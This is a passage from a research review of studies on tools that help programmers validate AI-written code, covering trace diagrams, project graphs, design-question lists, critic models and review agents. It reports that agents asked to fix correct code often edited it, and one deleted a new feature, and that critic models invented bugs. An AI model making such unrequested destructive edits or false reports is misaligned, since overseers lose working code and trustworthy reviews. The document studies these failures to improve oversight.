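Participants gave 100 answers in each format. Wrong answers fell from 24 to 5, and the time per question fell by more than half. None of the other three studies shows as clear a gain. The experiment did not measure cognitive load, and participants did not make decisions about finished code.

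The questions also suited the tool. The diagram colours failed actions red, which makes a question about where an error occurred much easier to answer. In practice, a reviewer also has to decide which errors matter. One user's diagram contained three red nodes. One marked a search request that was refused because the agent had sent too many, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two marked failures that occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, and these kept it from producing the report the user had asked for.

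Many faults produce no red node in the diagram. When the agent's code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ignored refunds, every command could still succeed. A diagram of that session might have no red nodes, and a programmer could take their absence as a sign that the code was right, as some people did with unhighlighted code.

VibeTrace also has a feature that turns a user's corrections into reusable instructions for the agent. The abstract reports that this feature raised an agent's success rate on a benchmark from 65.0% to 68.0%, which is only three extra successes in 100 runs. The benchmark's own checker supplied the corrections in that test, so no person reviewed anything.

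### Vibe-GUIDE: a graph beside the chat

Vibe-GUIDE sends the project's files to a language model, which draws a graph of up to about eight boxes. Each box represents a part of the software and has a name that describes what that part does, such as "Budget Tracking & Alerts", rather than a file name. Arrows show how the parts work together. A box blinks while the coding agent reads or edits the files behind it, and boxes whose files the agent has changed stay marked until the next request. Users can open a box for more detail or request a change from it.

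Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 programmers to two equal groups. One group used the full tool, and the other used the same agent and chat without the graph. Everyone worked on a program that converts Markdown, a simple text notation, into web pages. They added numbered callout boxes, turned these into panels, and then merged the panel code with the code for tables of contents. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and participants built on their own results from one task to the next. Afterwards, they answered questions about the code, and a language model scored their answers without access to participants' group assignments.

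| Median | Graph | Chat only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the features they had built (0–16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Minutes on task 1 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Minutes on task 2 | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Minutes on task 3 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Mental demand (0–6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Effort (0–6) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4–20) | 17 | 18 |

The study's main outcome was understanding, and the two groups scored about the same. The researchers express differences as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random graph user scores higher than a random chat user minus the chance of the reverse. For understanding it was +0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to +0.53, so there could still be a considerable effect in either direction. Both groups did badly. Each group earned 44 of a possible 128 points for understanding code they had just added to the project.

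Chou and colleagues give more weight to the type of knowledge that earned the points. Graph users earned 37 of their 44 points for knowing how parts of the program relate and 7 for knowing where code is located. Chat users earned 27 for relationships and 17 for locations. This pattern is plausible, since the graph displays relationships and hides file names, but over the full test the intervals for both differences included zero. Participants could also consult their interface while answering, so graph users could look up some relationships instead of remembering them. That advantage may be useful, since they would also have the graph at work, but it isn't evidence that they had learned more.

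The timing result is stronger. Chat users took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while graph users took 0.4 minutes longer. The interval for this difference excluded zero (delta −0.80, from −0.95 to −0.37). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and had looked at many measures, so they call it a candidate for replication.

All 48 attempts passed their tests, so task completion couldn't be used to judge whether the graph helped. Participants had the tests and could paste the task description into the chat. All eight graph users admitted that they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. The graph listed the parts affected by a change in 19 cases, and participants looked at one of those parts before their next request in only 9 of them. When asked about checking, one participant wanted to see diffs and another wanted to write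 tests that the agent couldn't see.

People who used the graph trusted the agent slightly less. Chou and colleagues suggest that the graph kept them mentally involved, which may be true. But as with security warnings, people can become more suspicious without getting better at judging code.

### Aporia: decisions the programmer can see

Aporia deals most directly with choices the programmer never made, which it presents as yes-or-no questions. In the mailing-list example, one question might be whether the system should remember people who unsubscribe. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. Aporia shows five questions at a time because people in pilot sessions felt overwhelmed by more. Participants made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, although the researchers had to judge what counted as a decision in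 the Claude Code chats.

Kasibatla and colleagues mainly measured how often participants' descriptions of their rules conflicted with the code. Of the outcomes in these four studies, this comes closest to measuring overreliance. For example, the participant who was wrong about who could open papers' PDFs had accepted a real hole in the access rules. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that such conflicts were 79% less likely with Aporia than with Claude Code, but the average rates (4.7% and 12.1%) imply a reduction of 61%.

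But a description that matches the code shows only that the programmer knows what the code does. If a participant decides that reviewers may see each other's names, and the code allows it, the study counts a match even if the conference would consider this a mistake. The measure also leaves out rules in the code that participants didn't mention. These averaged 1.71 per person with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance.

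Participants used each tool for a fixed time, so the experiment can't show whether answering the questions adds time overall. Average effort ratings were similar, at 1.86 with Aporia and 2.14 with Claude Code.

Kasibatla and colleagues also argue that Aporia made confidence more stable. Participants rated their confidence before and after describing their rules in detail. The two ratings were significantly correlated when participants used Aporia (0.70) but not when they used Claude Code (0.26). A rough test of the difference between the two correlations gives p = .16, so the evidence that the tools differ in this respect is weak, and confidence can be stable without being accurate.

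The quality of the list depends on the model's questions. If none of them covers the old spreadsheet, a programmer who has just answered twenty sensible questions may still assume that they covered everything. Users can add their own decisions, but these may be impossible to carry out. One participant added a decision to exclude reviewers who had mentored a paper's authors, although the project had no data about mentoring.

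### Comments from another model

All four aids leave the programmer to find the fault, but a second model can instead review the code and point out problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early model of this kind from OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train the model to write better critiques. Each comment in a critique quotes the code it refers to.

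CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Its critiques could be made longer, which caught more real bugs but also produced more false claims.

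Some contractors started from the critic's comments and edited them. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic's own. Their rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints was between the rates for contractors alone and the critic alone. These contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments and seldom added new ones.

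This experiment measured the quality of written critiques, mostly of short pieces of code with known bugs. A side result bears more directly on whether people accept an answer. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, and showed people its comments whenever it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Most of these answers weren't code, and the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They also don't show how often the critic's comments led people to abandon a correct judgement.

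In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, many of them affecting maintainability rather than causing wrong behaviour. Developers worked without AI comments, with a review by GPT-4, or with a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as an AI review.

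Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported. Its help increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones. Developers who had an AI review concentrated on the places covered in it, while those without one commented on many different parts of the code. Developers' confidence was about the same in all three conditions.

Even the perfect list saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This may remain true with models better than GPT-4, which will report more serious bugs but whose comments developers will still have to check. Directing developers' attention with the perfect list did no harm because the list was complete, but a real reviewer's list will be incomplete and could draw attention away from the problems it misses.

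### What review agents catch by themselves

Review agents have improved a great deal since 2024. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had found some of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people had discovered the rest only afterwards. The researchers gave review agents the original changes without telling them that there was a bug.

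The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards, counting only its five top-ranked comments. It averaged 71.9% across the two groups, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

These figures test agents, not people aided by agents. Yang and colleagues do report that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but they calculated this without having anyone work with the agent. In their sample, people had by definition caught all the bugs found before merge and missed all the others. With half the bugs in each group, the combined figure is:

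0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

The calculation assumes that people recognise every correct comment and still find everything they would have found alone. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study looked mostly at the code that the AI review commented on.

The agents did worst on the changes where reviewers most need help. They missed more bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in changes where spotting the bug required knowledge from outside the diff. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on two very large company projects. The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

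In one case, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do, and every model approved the code even though it didn't do that. A participant in the bigram experiment made the same mistake after trusting a comment about alphabetical order. Coding agents increase this risk because the same model often writes the code, the comments and the description.

Every change in this benchmark contained a bug, so the results don't show how agents review correct code. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review. Those that didn't match the known bug may have identified other real problems or wasted the reader's time. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) therefore scores review agents on the known bugs they find and on the share of their comments that a developer could act on.

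Developers' responses to CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent, suggest that bad comments are still common enough to matter. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) urges toolmakers to reduce basic misunderstandings of the lines under review. It also finds that a model can learn to predict which comments developers will reject, so a tool could hide them. This would save time, but because the filter would learn from developers' decisions, including their mistakes, it would also hide correct warnings that they usually dismiss.

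*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five code changes that were already correct. Depending on the model, the agents edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs, and one model removed the new feature in 5 of its 25 runs. The request to "fix" may have encouraged these edits. When the agents also received the results of an automatic rule checker, which had found nothing to correct, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

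## How far the laboratory tasks resemble programming work

Most people in experiments on validation aids had reason to expect a fault, similar to the reason agents had when they rewrote correct code that researchers had asked them to fix. Four of the five candidates in the TiCoder experiment were wrong, as were all five suggestions in LEAP's bigram task and every completion in the highlighting experiment. Working programmers see a different mix of correct and incorrect suggestions. They also deal with larger programs, vaguer requirements and newer models. Each of these differences could make an aid look better or worse in an experiment than it would be at work.

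### When a rejection is justified

Kaufman and Murali's participants rejected 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones, in an experiment where half the assertions were incorrect. Suppose people judge 1,000 items at those rates, first with 500 wrong items and then with 50:

| Wrong items in 1,000 | Wrong items rejected | Right items rejected | Share of rejections that are justified | Correct decisions |
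| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 245 | 130 | 65% | 615 |
| 50 | 25 | 247 | 9% | 728 |

When 50 of 1,000 items are wrong, people discard about ten right items for every wrong one they catch. Checking is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong item does more than ten times as much harm as discarding a right one. Someone who accepted everything would make 950 correct decisions, 222 more than the people who checked.

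Experiments in which most of the code is wrong overstate the benefit of any aid that works by making people suspicious, because participants see little correct code that they could reject by mistake. These experiments also leave more room to improve on guessing. If four of TiCoder's five candidates had been right, a random guess would have succeeded 80% of the time, and no aid could have added more than 20 percentage points.

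### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

The calculation assumes that people reject wrong items at the same rate however rare they are. But research on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this also happens to trained radiologists and airport screeners.

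Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target with searches in which about half did. People were much more inclined to answer "nothing there" when targets were rare, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell images with a target from images without one hardly changed (0.13, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.37). Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so researchers may have left weak results unpublished, and the true shift may be smaller. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

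None of this evidence comes from code review. A weapon in a suitcase is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, whereas a function that ignores refunds may contain no line that looks wrong. The shift also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. They also cite classification experiments without feedback in which the shift reversed, and people flagged more doubtful cases as real ones became rarer.

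When accepted code works, programmers see within minutes that they were right to accept it, but a silent fault may not show up for months. This probably makes them more inclined to accept suggestions. The closest hint from programming is in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where a single task with correct code seemed to undo the alertness that an obvious fault had caused, though very few people were involved.

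Suppose programmers do lean further towards accepting, and accept 90% of right items instead of the 74% in the second row of the table, with the same discrimination. They would then accept about 75% of wrong items, so 37 of the 50 errors would get through instead of 25. But they would discard only 95 right items instead of 247, and would make more correct decisions overall (868). So laboratory tasks probably exaggerate the value of general suspicion, while possibly understating how many errors unaided programmers miss.

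### Short tasks with clear requirements

In the TiCoder experiment, Fakhoury and colleagues wanted participants to know what the code should do, so the interviewer answered questions about the request. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describe a harder job, and one says that AI-generated code is harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent". People who lack a clear specification presumably make worse decisions than the participants in these experiments did, whether or not they have an aid.

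Some aids would become less useful than others when programmers don't know exactly what the code should do. A runtime value helps only a person who knows what the value should be, and someone who doesn't know whether an empty list is a valid input can't answer a question about it. Aporia's design questions might become more useful, since they bring up choices that nobody has made yet.

Checking also takes up a larger share of small tasks than of real programming work. In the open tasks that Ferdowsi and colleagues set, participants spent much of their time breaking the problem down and wording requests, so they spent a smaller share of their time reading suggestions than in the fixed tasks. An aid that halves checking time saves a sixth of the total time if checking takes a third of the task, but only a twentieth if checking takes a tenth.

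### Participants who know they are there to judge

Programmers at work don't always examine what they approve. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people review before a project adopts them. In these studies, 64.7% of pull requests received no comments and 18% received an approval such as "looks good to me". A careful reviewer may have nothing to say, so these numbers don't measure neglect directly.

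Code review records are also becoming less reliable. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, cite a vendor's finding that organisations merged 31.3% more pull requests without review when their AI use was highest than when it was lowest. They point out that part of this rise could come from unrecorded reviews, because some developers now review changes in a conversation with an agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request.

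An attentive control group needs less help than ordinary programmers would, which makes an aid look less useful than it is. But attentive participants who are given the aid also read it, which makes it look more useful. The first effect may be larger for live values, which appear whether or not the programmer asks for them. The second is a bigger concern for aids that take effort to use, such as a project map that the user has to open and study.

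### Time limits

The ten-minute limit in the highlighting experiment cut off 70% of participants in two of the three conditions, and 44% in the third. A limit like this can make a gain in speed look like a gain in accuracy. Suppose everyone takes eleven minutes to finish a task without an aid and nine minutes with it. Given enough time, everyone finishes either way and the aid saves two minutes. With a ten-minute limit, the aid appears to raise success from 0% to 100% and to save only one minute.

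The limit affects cognitive load too. Vasconcelos and colleagues report an average load of 35.6 out of 100 for people who finished in time and 53.4 for those who didn't. If finishing were all that mattered, the average load in each condition would be:

- no highlights: 0.70 × 53.4 + 0.30 × 35.6 = 48.1
- edit model: 0.44 × 53.4 + 0.56 × 35.6 = 43.4

The actual averages were 49.5 and 43.5, and the difference wasn't significant. About 4.7 of the 6 points by which the edit model appeared to reduce the load could come from more people finishing.

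LEAP's Pandas result also partly reflects its time limit. This objection applies less to the TiCoder experiment, because participants used only about a third of their 15 minutes on average.

### Small samples and new users

The TiCoder, LEAP and highlighting experiments had 15, 17 and 30 participants. Experiments this small miss real effects, as the Fisher calculation for LEAP showed, and exaggerate the effects they do detect. With no failures among people who had live values, the LEAP result could be statistically significant only if at least 56% of the controls failed. If the true failure rate among controls were one in three, such a result would overstate it.

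Nobody has shown whether professionals would benefit more or less than students from any of these aids. Most participants in the LEAP and TiCoder experiments came from universities, but those in the highlighting experiment worked for a technology company. Experience made no detectable difference to how well people judged assertions, yet advanced programmers fixed far more silent faults than beginners did.

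Inexperience with the tools may matter more. Sixteen of the 30 people in the highlighting experiment had never used an AI completion tool, and everyone had at most ten minutes with each kind of highlight. One LEAP participant said they would look at the live values sooner next time, because they had focused on whether the code resembled their own solution instead of whether it worked. Practice could therefore increase the benefit of live values, but it could just as well teach people to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

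### Models from 2022 and 2023

The highlighting experiment used Codex output from June 2022, LEAP used text-davinci-003, and TiCoder's wrong candidates came from GPT-3.5. Highlighting some of these models' mistakes would save a programmer less work now, because a coding agent would find them as soon as it ran the code. One Codex completion, for example, contained syntax from another programming language. The missing tie rule in LEAP's bigram task is more likely to remain a problem, because the code runs and returns a sensible answer.

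TiCoder's simulation gives some idea of what happens as models improve. These are the results on one set of Python problems after a single pass/fail question:

| Model | Top answer right without the question | With it | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen-6B | 15% | 29% | 14 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 28% | 50% | 22 |
| code-davinci-002 | 48% | 68% | 20 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 70% | 81% | 11 |

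The mid-range models gained most from the question, because the weakest had fewer right answers to uncover and the strongest had fewer wrong ones to remove. A model of late 2026 would solve nearly all of these short problems on the first attempt, so the question would add very little.

Harder tasks could make help necessary again. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that agents' patches on a standard benchmark were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even when they solved the problem. Longer patches give programmers more code to search for each fault. An aid designed for a ten-line function may be no use for these patches, even if programmers need help more.

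### Code the programmer helped to produce

In most of these experiments, participants judged code they had not seen before, written in response to someone else's request. At work, programmers have usually written the request themselves and may have corrected several attempts. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether this involvement helps in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*.

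The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each received three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one task themselves and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Both solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted errors in these solutions and in a program for the third task, for example by negating a condition or adding one to a number, and asked participants to find the errors without running the code. Participants didn't know in advance that they would have to do this. The researchers had told them that the study was about code quality and efficiency so that they wouldn't study the code unusually closely.

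| Average | Written alone | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The main measure was time per error found. Participants found errors significantly faster in their own code than in chatbot code (p = .043), and much faster in chatbot code than in unseen code (p < .001). Unseen programs contained five errors and the others four, so the percentages aren't perfectly comparable. Using the chatbot saved ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching, though participants also missed more errors.

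This suggests that experiments with unfamiliar code make validation harder than it is for someone who helped produce the code. But the experiment by Oertel and colleagues probably exaggerates the advantage of having helped, because they planted their errors after participants had seen a working version, and anyone who remembered that version could notice the change. When an AI makes a mistake, the programmer has never seen the code without it, so remembering the code doesn't help, although understanding the task still does.

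Programmers also vary in how involved they are in writing the code. People who kept more of the chatbot's code, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent understood their own code substantially less well than those who used a chatbot. The unfamiliar code in laboratory tasks may therefore be fairly realistic for a programmer who hands a whole feature to an agent.

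Hiding the purpose of the experiment also gave some indication of how people check code when they don't expect to be tested on it. Participants didn't use the saved time for extra testing. They ran the supplied tests about as often with the chatbot as without it, and ten said they checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Why researchers use artificial tasks

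In ordinary work, nobody knows which accepted suggestions are wrong. Researchers can count the bugs that people fix later, but not the undiscovered ones, and they rarely learn when a programmer rejected a correct suggestion. In a prepared task, researchers know the right answer in advance and can score every decision.

Giving everyone the same code also removes a large source of chance variation. If participants wrote their own prompts, some would receive correct suggestions and others broken ones, and that alone could produce a difference between the groups. Ferdowsi and colleagues held the suggestions constant for this reason, and they warn that reading times from their open tasks should be interpreted with caution. Fakhoury and colleagues prevented participants from editing the code because they wanted to measure judgement, not skill at repair. These controls make it easier to separate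 the remaining explanations for a result, but they don't always identify the cause. TiCoder, for example, combines tests with a shorter list of suggestions, so either could explain a difference in results.

Including many wrong items also makes the estimate of how people judge them more precise. Kaufman and Murali collected 737 judgements, roughly 370 of them on incorrect assertions. If only one assertion in twenty had been incorrect, about 37 judgements would have been on incorrect assertions. The uncertainty around the 49% would then have grown from about 5 percentage points either way to about 16, if the judgements are treated as independent.

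Researchers could keep this advantage and still learn about rare errors by giving one group of participants mostly wrong code and another mostly right code, then comparing how the aid affects discrimination and bias in each group. The group with mostly right code would need to make many more judgements per person.

### Attempts to close the gap

Wang and colleagues argue that research on coding agents has neglected people, and that researchers mostly measure whether an agent can finish harder and harder tasks alone, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive. They propose measuring verifiability, defined as the expected agreement between a person's judgement and the true answer. If agreement means the share of correct decisions, the score can change with the share of wrong items even if people's ability to judge them stays the same.

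They suggest two ways to get more data. The first is to simulate users, though they acknowledge that current simulated users are too alike and too cooperative. TiCoder's simulated programmer was also unrealistic, because it never gave a wrong answer. The second is to collect data from tools in daily use. The company behind the code editor Cursor records more than 400 million decisions a day to accept or reject suggestions, and has used them to improve what its tool suggests and when. Such records show which suggestions programmers accept, but not whether they were right to accept them.

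A field experiment would randomly give an aid to some programmers, or switch it on for some changes, during their normal work. None of the experiments on validation aids described so far both did this and measured whether programmers made correct acceptance decisions. The Rasoi study, on developers' own projects, came closest to normal work, but it had no comparison group. Researchers could plant known faults in real changes to see which ones people catch, then remove the faults before release. Visual-search research suggests that planted faults might make programmers more careful than usual, because people were readier to report targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

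Treude and Baltes plan an experiment on what reviewers should see beside an agent's change. They reviewed 50 documents by companies, open-source maintainers and others about alternatives to pull requests, and found no measurements of whether any of the proposals improves review. For example, several companies already save the full record of an agent's session for reviewers, but haven't tested whether the record helps reviewers find defects.

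The experiment will compare four kinds of review material:

1. the diff alone
2. the diff with the prompt that produced it
3. the diff with a short summary of the reasons for the change
4. the diff with the full session record

The researchers will measure the defects that developers find, their false alarms, whether they accept the right changes, and how long they take. None of the four studies of aids for reviewing agents' work measured all of these. Together, the measures could show whether a session record helps reviewers catch more faults or only gives them more to read, and whether a summary speeds up reviews but leads people to accept wrong changes. The published plan doesn't specify how many of the changes will contain defects, so it's unclear how closely the mix will resemble what reviewers see at work.
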